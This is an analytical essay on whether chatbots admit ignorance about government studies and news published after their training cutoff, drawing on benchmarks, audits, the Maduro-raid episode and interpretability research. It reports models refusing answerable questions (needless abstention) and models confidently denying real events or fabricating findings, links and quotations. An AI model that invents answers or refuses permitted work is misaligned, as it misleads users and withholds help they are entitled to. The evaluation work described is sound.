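Both models reached the correct conclusion less than half the time. Prior and colleagues attribute the correct conclusions to the fact that many legal questions have only two possible answers, but random guessing between two answers should have given ChatGPT-5.1 about 57 correct conclusions. It is more likely that the models often applied the old law, which leads to the wrong conclusion on these questions. Some questions may have more than two possible answers, so a score below half does not prove this. In the terms used for government studies, applying the old law is substitution rather than fabrication,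 because the old rule was real, and the model may have recalled it perfectly.

The prompt told the models to rely solely on the legal texts provided, and to reply with a set sentence if the information was not sufficient. In this part of the test the researchers provided no legal texts, so a model that followed the instruction exactly would have refused all 115 questions. Claude refused 22 and ChatGPT-5.1 refused none. Because the prompt called for refusals, it is doubtful that Claude's show it sometimes noticed the gap in its knowledge.

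The researchers also used the prompt on 113 questions about older versions of the law, which newer models could well have learned. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused 19. The table covers different models, so the comparison is only approximate, but Claude models seem to have refused about as often when they might have known the answer as when they could not have.

Some of the few answers that used the new law may have come from training data that already described it. Parliaments pass laws before they take effect, so a model whose training ended in October 2024 could have read about a change due in January. The grading is also somewhat uncertain, because the judge agreed less well with a legal expert on answers given from memory or with web search (kappas of about 0.6) than on answers based on supplied texts (0.73 to 0.81).

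The biggest difference from the AISI case is that the tenant's question gives no sign that the law has changed. It includes a date, but the subject looks familiar. A question about AISI's July 2026 study names something the model may have no record of, which should make the missing information easier to detect. The German result therefore applies best to questions such as "What is the unemployment rate?" or "What does the government recommend?", where the model has an older answer and the question doesn't mention a new publication.

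Pęzik and colleagues found a similar case while building LLMLagBench. They indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a factory worker with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed medical attention. The model relied on older, looser American standards. Its answer omitted the fact that the EU had adopted that value as its limit in February 2024, and contained no indication that the information might be out of date.

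Some developers now try to train this habit out of their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a new family of open models whose training data included questions about current statistics, policies and regulatory records. When a question gave no clear date or version, the correct response was "I don't know." That rule covers the unemployment question, but it doesn't cover a question that names a July 2026 study, because that question includes a date.

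### Public services in the UK

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested chatbots on information the government gives citizens. In February 2026, Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reported that the chatbots "rarely admitted when they didn't know". In one of its examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order.

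Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website, and had a language model write questions and answers from them in the style of people asking for advice on Reddit. The collection contains 22,066 question-answer pairs, a number the Open Data Institute rounded in its press release. Seven of the models tested received 7,355 of these questions each, and the four ChatGPT models received 500.

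Each of the 11 models abstained on at most 1.4% of the questions. Qwen3-32B never abstained, ChatGPT 5.2 abstained once in 500 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 0.4%. The software that detected abstentions mistook about one in 150 ordinary answers for an abstention, and only Kimi K2's rate, 1.4%, was clearly higher than that. Showing the models three sample answers first hardly changed these rates.

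The software may also have missed some abstentions. It counted one only when its confidence was at least 92.5%, and it treated an answer with a disclaimer as an ordinary answer. A chatbot that gave a doubtful answer and suggested checking with the tax office would not have counted as abstaining.

Gov.uk is a large public website that probably features heavily in training data, so the models should be able to answer most of the questions correctly. A low abstention rate is worrying only if the models also answer when they lack the information, which the accuracy scores suggest they do.

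Majithia and colleagues split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the reference answer. They combined two shares:

- precision, the share of the chatbot's claims that the reference answer supports
- recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1

The score is the harmonic mean of the two. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81, with a very wide spread, so most of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority were very poor. It abstained only once, so it gave nearly all of the poor answers as if it knew. The Open Data Institute describes the same pattern as a "long tail" that undermines trust.

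The scores may be too high. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average, 0.87, although its answers contained about 17 more claims than the reference answers. Because recall can't exceed 1, an average of 0.87 requires precision of at least 77%, and a short reference answer seems unlikely to support more than three-quarters of the claims in a much longer one. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, probably scored the answers too high. It is a small model and was also one of the 11 in the test.

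The main lesson for unread studies is that chatbots rarely volunteer that they don't know the answer to an ordinary question about government. It is unclear from these questions whether they would do so when asked about a document published after their training cutoff.

### News from after the cutoff

*LLMLagBench* asks models about dated news events to find out when their knowledge ends. Pęzik and colleagues recorded how often each model declined to answer questions about events after the last measured break in its knowledge. The results are encouraging for some models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%. Grok-4 declined 77%, Kimi K2 67% and Grok-3 58%. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had the lowest rate at 13%.

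The average scores show that most answers were wrong when models didn't decline. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, averaged 0.19 out of 2 on later events. Any response that scored earned at least 1 point, so at most 19% of its responses scored. It declined 32% of the time, which means at least 49% of its responses were attempts that scored zero. The same calculation works for other models.

| Model | Declined | Average score (out of 2) | Attempted and scored zero |
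|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.6% | 0.14 | at least 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2% | 0.19 | at least 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.1% | 0.13 | at least 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 0.05 | at most 5% |

The two Gemma models come from the same developer and generation, but the larger one declined to answer far more often. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be more prone to invent answers about recent events. Size can't be the only factor, since GPT-OSS-120B is more than four times as large as Gemma 3 27B and declined less often.

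In another pair, further training apparently made the model much more willing to answer. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly every question about 2025, and the 15 answers it attempted were all wrong. A version of the same model that a Polish group had trained further earned full or partial marks on 47 of 252 questions from after its cutoff, so it must have attempted at least that many.

A model that refuses often can end up declining questions it could answer. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, and 47% of those about events between then and December 2024, a period its training data covered at least in part. Grok-4 declined only 6.5% of questions about events before its cutoff. Claude was safer on events it couldn't know about, but Grok-4 was better at distinguishing them from events it could know about. Some of Claude's refusals about earlier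 events were surely right, because a model may not know about a news story from any given year.

A model can give a wrong answer about a recent event without inventing anything. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of the boxer George Foreman, who died on 21 March 2025. Asked for the date of his death, a model might answer that he is still alive. Answering that a real study does not exist is a similar error.

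These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The answers to these questions are also harder to guess than AISI's headline finding, and a model may be less likely to decline to answer when a plausible answer is easy to guess.

### How much the wording matters

The main weakness of these refusal rates is that Pęzik and colleagues' prompt invites the model to write "I don't know", which can change the rates greatly.

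In *Depth and Autonomy* (2025), a paper on using language models in social science, researchers asked a model to list pieces of evidence when it had none to report, 50 times under each of four conditions.

| Number of items the prompt allowed | Average without an option to abstain | Average with the option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5.26 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 10 | 7.36 | 0.16 |

The first row is more surprising because the model could have answered "zero" without breaking any rule, yet it invented about five items on average. When the prompt offered a way to abstain, the model abstained in all 50 runs. In the second row, the range ruled out zero, but the model still abstained in 49 of 50 runs and invented eight items in the other. Further tests found the same weakness, to varying degrees, in all four leading models tested.

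Permission to abstain doesn't always work. Prior and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5.1 a ready-made refusal, which it never used. The difference may be that the model in *Depth and Autonomy* had no plausible answer to give, while ChatGPT-5.1 had learned an old law that seemed to fit. A model asked about the AISI study is probably somewhere in between, since it may have learned several similar estimates but not the one in question.

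The format of the answer can matter as much as permission. In *PhantomFill* (2026), models had to fill in forms in which one field had no answer, and they invented an entry between 2% and 100% of the time, depending on the format. Earlier work found that strict formats make models somewhat less accurate on questions that do have answers, which is a much smaller effect.

Most tests of abstention let the model reply in ordinary sentences, and the results may not hold when it has to fill in a form. Even those results aren't reassuring. *AbstentionBench* combined 20 sets of unanswerable or underspecified questions and, as *PhantomFill* summarises it, found that leading models abstained inconsistently. The subtitle of *AbstentionBench*, "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions", indicates that this includes models that reason at length before they answer.

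The IMF experiment used a restrictive format. Tebrake and colleagues asked for their table as a CSV file, which holds plain values separated by commas. ChatGPT could have left cells blank, but the format has no natural place to note that a figure is missing or comes from an older issue. This may explain some of the wrong growth rates. An analyst who asks a chatbot to put the findings of ten government studies into a spreadsheet has the same problem, and a false entry for a study the model hasn't read will look just like the others.

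### Names that are almost right

Much of this evidence comes from models that are at least a year old. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) includes a current one, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The study examined when models that label texts about public figures draw on memory instead of the text, and first checked which names each model recognised. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 92.7% of the real public figures and claimed to know only about 5% of the made-up names. But when a real name was slightly altered, the model took it for the real person 66% of the time.

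The low figure for made-up names is encouraging, although the test used names of people rather than titles of studies, and the model only had to say whether it knew them. The older models tested in PhantomBench, by contrast, often treated invented terms and events as real, particularly when the question was worded as if they existed.

The high figure for near misses is harder to judge. Someone who misspells a politician's name usually means that politician, and a chatbot that recognises this is being helpful. But a small difference in the title of a government study often means a different study. The titles of this year's and last year's editions of an annual report may differ by only one digit, and a user who asks about the new one doesn't want the old findings. If a model treats titles the way Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated names, it will be fairly good at rejecting a study that resembles nothing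 it has read, and much worse at distinguishing a new edition of a report from one it has read.

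## What changes when the chatbot can search the web

A chatbot with web search can find a study that was not in its training data, read it and report the finding. In 2024, a journalist quoted by Nieman Lab asked three chatbots about an article the journalist's publication had just released. ChatGPT and Claude guessed at its subject but said they had no access to it. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, closely summarised the article's conclusions and evidence in 287 words.

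Search also changes what counts as a good answer. A chatbot answering from memory is right to say "I don't know what AISI found" about a study it hasn't read, but with search on, that answer usually means the search failed. If a user asks about an invented study, a search that finds nothing gives the chatbot some reason to doubt that the study exists, a reason it never has when answering from memory.

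A chatbot that searches the web has to get several steps right to answer a question correctly. The table uses invented examples about AISI's July 2026 study.

| Step | What can go wrong | Sign in the answer | Sign in the search log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The chatbot answers from memory | An old figure or a denial, with no links | No queries |
| Choosing the query | The query is too broad | Material from before July 2026 | No title, agency or date in the query |
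| Finding the report | The chatbot reads only press coverage | "Four months", with a link to a news site | AISI's page never opened |
| Reading the document | Only part of the text reaches the model | A correct headline finding, with caveats missing or invented | Returned text that lacks the relevant passage |
| Picking the edition | The chatbot opens a similar report | "Four to eight months", or a result for Kimi K3 | A page with the wrong title or date |
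| Reporting the finding | The model misstates what it has read | A figure that conflicts with the linked page | The correct passage, in full |

Readers often can't tell from the answer alone which step failed. The chatbot could have taken "four to eight months" from memory or from the wrong report, and readers can find out which only by checking the log.

### The morning of the Maduro raid

The best-known failure at the first step came on 3 January 2026, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid on Caracas. About eight hours after the first explosions, a journalist asked four chatbots, for Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, "Why did the United States invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?" The journalist used the free, default versions because most people use those.

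Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources. Claude first replied that it had no information about an invasion and that none had happened as of its January 2025 cutoff. It then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events.

ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was still in power. It suggested that sensational headlines or social media misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity also rejected the premise and wrote that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025".

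Wired called this "expected behavior". The training data for ChatGPT 5.1 ended in September 2024, and the magazine reminded readers that chatbots are likely to be out of date. It quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also blamed the way developers train models and then freeze them.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Its researchers gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI had probably not retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the system had decided inconsistently when to search.

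Searching takes time and computing power, so most chatbots don't do it for every question. Routing software determines which questions trigger a search, and the companies don't disclose how it works. Perplexity told Wired that its software had classified a question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a "lower-tier model". The Tow Center argues that a company that advertises live search is responsible when the search fails to run on a plain question about current events, and calls the failure "a product defect".

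The Tow Center is right about the cutoffs. Claude and Gemini also had training data that ended long before the raid, and they found news reports that same morning. An old cutoff makes a search necessary but doesn't explain why a chatbot would fail to run one. This comparison is better evidence than the Tow Center's own retest, because ChatGPT's correct answer on 5 January may reflect a repair. Marcus wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that OpenAI had apparently patched the problem within a couple of hours, and a commenter on Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reported getting an up-to-date answer from ChatGPT on the afternoon of the raid. Nobody published ChatGPT's search log, so it is also possible that it searched that morning and found nothing useful.

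Whether this is a defect depends on who is responsible, and the Tow Center again has the better case, because users can't see the routing software or predict what it will do. But failing to search was only half the problem. A chatbot that hadn't searched could still have said that it had no record of an invasion, as Claude did at first. The Tow Center is too generous when it calls Perplexity's answer "technically accurate" because of the words "late 2025", even though the same answer said flatly that there had been no invasion.

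Marcus believes that AI companies fix chatbots' factual errors one at a time, as people point them out. If so, they will fix an embarrassing mistake about a war within hours, but a chatbot's denial that AISI published a study could go unnoticed for months because government studies rarely get as much attention.

### When the question doesn't mention the new study

The question about Maduro named the event, but users often don't know that anything has happened. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether chatbots find out about recent changes in such cases.

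The researchers listed deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the reported cutoffs of the eight models they tested. They asked a direct and an indirect question about each one. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. They asked directly whether he was alive, and indirectly by requesting veteran British computer scientists who could write the foreword to a new book. A model failed the indirect question if it recommended Hoare.

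A model might leave Hoare out by chance, not because its search turned up his death. To reduce this risk, the researchers first asked each indirect question three times with search off, and kept it only if the model recommended the person every time. If the model then left the person out with search on, the search had probably turned up the death.

The models searched with their developers' own tools, where available, and with a shared tool that recorded every query. The tests also compared low and high reasoning effort, settings that affect how much work a model does before it answers. When asked directly at high effort, the models got at least 96.5% of the questions about deaths right in every set-up but one. The exception was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro with its own search tool, which got 86% right.

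Accuracy fell sharply when the question didn't mention the change. These are the median drops, in percentage points, with the developers' own search tools:

| Change | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| Departure from office | 18.7 | 15.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives 27.5 as though it were the largest drop at high effort. It is the median, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro dropped by 51.5 points.)

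According to the search logs, the models failed mostly because they hadn't searched. In 13 of the 15 set-ups with the shared tool, at least 75% of the failures on questions about deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search at all on 68% of these questions at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80% of the time, close to the median for the other set-ups. Higher effort helped almost entirely by getting models to run the searches they otherwise skipped.

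All this happened even though the shared tool's instructions gave each model the current date and its knowledge cutoff, and told it to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. The models presumably didn't treat a request for a foreword as time-sensitive.

The drops don't show how often ordinary requests go wrong, because the researchers deliberately kept questions on which a model's memory would mislead it. But a model's memory is often misleading on questions about unread studies too, since the model has already learned an older figure.

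Someone who needs AISI's finding could ask for it in at least three ways:

- "What did AISI's July 2026 study on open-weight models and cyber find?"
- "How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?"
- "Write a paragraph for our hospital's security plan on how long we have to prepare before criminals can download today's best hacking models."

The first question names the study and gives a date, so it should be the most likely to trigger a search. The second is more direct than it looks because it asks for the figure that changed, just as "Is Tony Hoare alive?" asks about his death without mentioning it. The third is truly indirect because the hospital needs AISI's figure but doesn't ask for it. A chatbot could write a convincing paragraph around "six to ten months" without checking anything.

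Phukan and colleagues think that models check who holds an office more often than whether someone has died because people change jobs routinely. The gap between two groups of AI models and the unemployment rate also change routinely, so questions about them may prompt a search. Questions about official advice that has stood for ten years may be less likely to prompt one. Nobody seems to have tested this with government studies, so we can only guess how large the differences would be.

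A chatbot that can search the web may still search for the wrong thing. Some models in the experiment looked up a dead person's recent activities, found news from before the death, and took it as a sign that the person was still alive. Similarly, a search for "open-weight models hacking gap" could return the AISI official's June remark about a gap of five to seven months, and the chatbot might search no further.

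The European news project ChatEurope (2026) reports a similar pattern from its own chatbot, which received almost 89,700 messages in 16 months. The chatbot answers best when the user names a topic, a place and a period. With vaguer questions, it is more likely to use articles from a period the user didn't have in mind. The project gives no figures for this, and its chatbot searches a fixed collection of news articles instead of the web.

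### From the search results to the right page

A good query can still lead the chatbot to a newspaper article instead of the study. The British think tank IPPR examined more than 2,500 links in AI answers to 100 news questions in late 2025. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that journalism made up 40% of the sources and government websites 23%. The questions also covered sport and celebrities, so the share of government websites should be higher for a question about an official study.

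Each tool also relied heavily on one outlet, which on average received 34% of the tool's links to journalism. A mistake in that outlet's story about a study could therefore reach many users. Google's AI Overviews cited the BBC most, while Gemini and ChatGPT cited the Guardian most and the BBC not at all. Two chatbots could give different accounts of the same study because they drew on different news outlets.

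A chatbot can find a study's page without reading the whole study. The shared search tool in BlindToChange, for instance, returned titles, web addresses, dates and selected passages. For AISI's study, those passages would probably include the headline range but might leave out the footnotes.

A chatbot that can search the web may still receive only part of a long PDF. Suppose a health ministry publishes a 300-page report with the main table on page 12 and a note on page 280 that explains which hospitals it excludes. If the software passes only the first 50 pages to the model, the chatbot can quote the table correctly but wrongly describe it as covering every hospital. A tester can check for this by asking one question about the summary and another about an annex. If only the second answer is wrong, the tester can then check whether the annex text appears in the log.

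A chatbot that searches the web may also choose the wrong edition of a report, because an old one stays online and may have more links pointing to it than the new one. From mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and published the test as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right. But when asked how much money asylum seekers receive, several gave a weekly rate of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. TRT Haber doesn't say whether the chatbots had searched, so the old rate could have come from an outdated web page or from memory.

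Another error in the test almost certainly did involve a search. On 4 August, Gemini answered that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. A model could hardly have learned July's figures in training by 4 August, so Gemini must have found them online and calculated its own statistic from them.

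This kind of error is hard to spot because both numbers Gemini used were official. Even a judge that has the source page might accept the calculation. The answer key should therefore include the published figure and the exact period it covers, and the judge should flag any number the chatbot calculated itself.

Sometimes the chatbot finds the right text but leaves out too much of it. ChatEurope started with the fastest model available and found that its answers lacked details from the articles. The team switched to a slower, more capable model and reports that the answers improved considerably. When a chatbot answers questions about AISI's study, it is most likely to leave out the caveats.

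### Sources that don't support the answer

Links make an answer look checked, even when the linked pages don't support it. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. It seems to be the most recent multi-country audit of its kind, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited it in July.

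For the audit, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists then reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, as DW (2025) explains. They found:

- at least one significant problem of any kind in 45% of answers
- serious sourcing problems in 31%, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions
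- major accuracy problems in 20%, including invented details and outdated information

The last two groups overlap, since together they add up to more than 45%. At least 6% of answers must have had both problems.

Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The EBU attributes this largely to poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. The overall figure of 45% is therefore a poor estimate for any one of the four.

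Some of the errors resemble those chatbots make about studies they have not read. Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* gives several examples. Copilot gave wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary election because it missed the one in May 2025. Gemini denied that two Boeing astronauts had been stranded on the International Space Station. Perplexity wrongly claimed that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had published nothing about a controversy involving Elon Musk. In other cases the assistants invented links and quotations.

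The audit is a year old, and the assistants have changed. It also covered news, where events move quickly and broadcasters have a commercial interest in how AI companies use their work. The reviewers couldn't favour one assistant over another because the names were hidden, but they could still have been strict with all of them. The 31% is therefore not an estimate for current chatbots answering questions about government studies. It does show that a tester should grade the sources separately from the finding.

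For the AISI study, that means opening each link and checking whether the page exists, whether it is the study or an article about it, and whether it contains the claim. An answer can give the right range but link to a page that doesn't mention it, leaving the user with a true statement and no way to verify it. Few users would notice, because few open the links. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes a survey in which only 4% of people said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines.

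### The same questions under three conditions

A wrong answer with search on could mean that the chatbot didn't find the study or that it misunderstood it. To separate the two, the tester can ask the same questions with search off, with search on, and with search off but the document supplied. These constructed results are for 100 questions about unread studies:

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
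|---|---|---|---|
| Search off | 8 | 12 | 80 |
| Search on | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Document supplied | 90 | 6 | 4 |

The eight right answers with search off are lucky guesses or signs of a leak. Search raises the number of right answers from 8 to 60, but it also raises the number of wrong ones from 12 to 25, because the chatbot now attempts many questions on which it used to abstain. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, the chatbot scores 8 − 12c without search and 60 − 25c with it. Search is therefore better when c is below 4, the penalty that corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%.

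The totals don't show where the search went wrong, so the tester also has to compare the answers question by question. Suppose that of the 40 questions the chatbot failed to answer correctly with search on, it got 32 right with the document supplied. It could understand those findings, so the problem lay mostly in getting hold of them. The search log might then show:

- no search for 12 questions
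- a search that never reached the study for 8
- the wrong edition for 6
- the right study without the relevant passage for 4
- the relevant passage, misreported, for 2

The chatbot failed the remaining eight questions even when given the document. For those, the tester should check the question and the answer key before attributing the errors to the chatbot. It answered another two questions correctly with search on but incorrectly with the document supplied. This can happen when a news article states a finding more plainly than the report does.

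The IMF's experiment with ChatGPT showed that supplying the document doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The tester should first confirm that the whole text arrived, for example by asking for a sentence from the last page. Otherwise, a failed upload will look like a reading error by the chatbot.

If the log shows that the chatbot answered many questions without searching, it is worth adding a fourth condition in which the tester leaves search on and includes "Search the web before answering" in the prompt. If the chatbot then answers most of the 12 unsearched questions correctly, it was able to find the studies but hadn't searched for them. This condition shouldn't replace the ordinary search condition, since most users won't think to add the instruction.

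Developers' own search tools often show only part of what they did, so Phukan and colleagues also used a shared one. The two don't always perform alike, and at low effort the shared tool lowered accuracy on the indirect questions about deaths by up to 32 points for some models. A tester who wants to know what users experience should take the scores from the real product and use a separate tool with a full log only to investigate what caused them.

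Search results also change from day to day, so the tester should run all the conditions within a few hours of each other, save the pages the chatbot opened, and repeat the whole set on several days. The questions and the answer key should stay offline until the test is over, or the chatbot may find the key instead of the study.

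## Why models guess, and what makes them admit ignorance

When a chatbot doesn't search, or searches and finds nothing, the model has only its memory. Many models guess in that situation partly because they are scored in ways that reward guessing. But this doesn't explain why the same model invents a finding for one unread study and says "I don't know" about another. To find out, researchers have looked at what happens inside a model before it writes the first word of an answer.

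### Familiar names can switch off a refusal

Developers don't understand how their models do most of what they do, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that it declines to answer questions by default. It answers only when features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) switch that default off.

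VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* quotes the explanation that a question about something the model knows "activates a pool of features which inhibit this default circuit", which otherwise makes the model decline to answer. In Anthropic's example, reproduced in Maxim AI's *Tracing the Thoughts of Claude*, Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. The mechanism misfires when the model recognises a name but lacks the specific fact. VentureBeat suggests that this is why models can give false information about famous people while declining questions about obscure ones.

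A question about AISI's July study is close to the worst case for this mechanism. The model has probably learned a good deal about AISI, open-weight models and hacking tests, so the study is the only unfamiliar thing in the question. If the familiar names switch off the refusal, the model starts to answer without any information about the study's findings. It would probably abstain more often on a study from an agency that was absent from its training data, even though it has equally little information about the results of either study.

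A tester could check this by inventing a title and attributing it to AISI in half of the conversations and to an invented institute in the other half. If the model fabricated more often under AISI's name, that would fit the explanation but wouldn't prove it, because the model also has more material for a plausible guess when the agency is familiar. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model, and newer ones may work differently.

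### The push to answer comes first

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that make it more likely to answer or to abstain. A language model passes text through dozens of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at each word. Each part adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score each possible next token.

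The researchers listed the tokens that begin an admission of ignorance and counted all others as the start of an answer. They then calculated a margin:

margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. For example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one unanswerable question and answered it. The sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases. Because the margin is a sum, the researchers could also work out how much each part contributed to it.

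They tested ten open models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones had no definitive answer, were about a passage that lacked the answer, or needed several documents, one of which had been removed. The margin was usually lower on the unanswerable questions, so the models had some internal sign that the answer was missing. But the margin was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

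To find the parts responsible, the researchers gave each part a dial that could turn down its output. A program adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. It then kept adjusting them under steady pressure to open every dial and, separately, to close every dial. Most dials moved with the pressure. In the median model, 5.2% of the parts had dials that resisted, and the researchers call these parts the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

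Through about the first 80% of the layers, the running total moved towards answering, even on unanswerable questions that the models went on to decline. The parts that promote abstention mostly act later, and often too weakly. Amplifying them by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even with these parts amplified a thousandfold, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

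However, removing the parts that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often. It flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Dividing the parts into those that promote answering and those that promote abstaining is therefore too simple. The dials pick out parts that add more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so the removed parts also help the model tell the two apart.

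The researchers then trained a small program to decide from the contributions of these parts whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone. Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half of the questions were unanswerable, which fits the other figures, the share of those that the models answered fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. This smaller improvement is the one that matters for unread studies. The program needs access to the model's internal activity, so users of commercial chatbots can't add it.

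None of the questions was about a document published after the models were trained. In two of the three sets, the model was given a text that lacked the answer, whereas a question about an unread study comes with no text. The results show how a model can answer despite signs that it shouldn't, but not how strong those signs are when the model hasn't read the study.

The two accounts also differ on whether refusing or answering comes first. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default unless familiarity overrides the refusal, while in the ten open models the push to answer comes first and the refusal often fails to override it. Both accounts could be right, since the models and questions were different. In either case, a model can start answering without having the fact it needs.

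### Training on "I don't know"

Developers can try to change this by training models on questions whose correct answer is an admission of ignorance. *K2-Horizon* describes how its developers produced such questions. A language model wrote six question-and-answer pairs for each passage from a public source, with a supporting quotation for each answer. Checks then removed badly worded questions and unsupported answers. A model reviewed the remaining pairs and replaced an answer with "[IDK]" if it depended on a particular source, as a product's calorie count does, or on an unstated date.

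The developers also used such questions in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0.25 and a wrong answer earned nothing. On an [IDK] question, declining to answer earned 1 point and any attempt to answer earned nothing.

The model doesn't see which kind of question it has been given. Let q be the probability that it is an [IDK] question, and p the probability that the model's answer would be right if it is not. Answering earns (1 − q) × p on average, and abstaining earns (1 − q) × 0.25 + q. Answering is therefore better only if

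p > 0.25 + q / (1 − q)

When q is zero, the model should answer if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. When q is 20%, it needs more than a 50% chance, and when q is above about 43%, it should always abstain.

For a question about AISI's July 2026 study, the 0.25 points for abstaining probably matter more than the relabelling. The question has a date, and the reviewing model may or may not treat a study's finding as specific to one source. If the question counts as answerable, a model scores higher on average by abstaining on the cost of a cyber range attempt, which it could hardly guess. It could still score higher by guessing the headline range, where its chance of being right may be above 25%.

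The developers measured the effect with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models abstain. Its non-hallucination score is roughly 100% minus the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Stage of the largest K2-Horizon model | Correct | Non-hallucination score | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
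|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.5% | 15.1% | about 65% |
| Version trained on instructions and abstention | 23.8% | 20.8% | about 60% |
| After merging with four other specialised versions | 24.5% | 34.9% | about 49% |
| Final model | 23.0% | 74.7% | about 19% |

Wrong answers fell by more than two-thirds, and the model gave almost as many correct answers as before. But the reinforcement learning on abstention accounts for only a small part of this. The biggest improvement came with the final round of training, which used many kinds of data, so we can't tell from the table how much the [IDK] questions helped. The developers also used AA-Omniscience's own prompt to generate sample answers to these questions, so the model may abstain less often when a user asks an ordinary question without that prompt.

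A model can know more without guessing more. In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 40.1% of the questions correctly and had a non-hallucination score of 60.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 42.7% correctly but scored only 7.4% on non-hallucination, so it answered about 53% of all questions wrong when it could have abstained.

However, a model trained this way may answer an undated question about the unemployment rate with only "I don't know" instead of the latest figure it has learned.

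### Telling a new event from its neighbours

A model that has learned about one edition of a report should still abstain from answering questions about the next. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, using invented events from the 2030s, including a typhoon and a football World Cup. They trained three small models on news articles about the events, then on pairs of answers, to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

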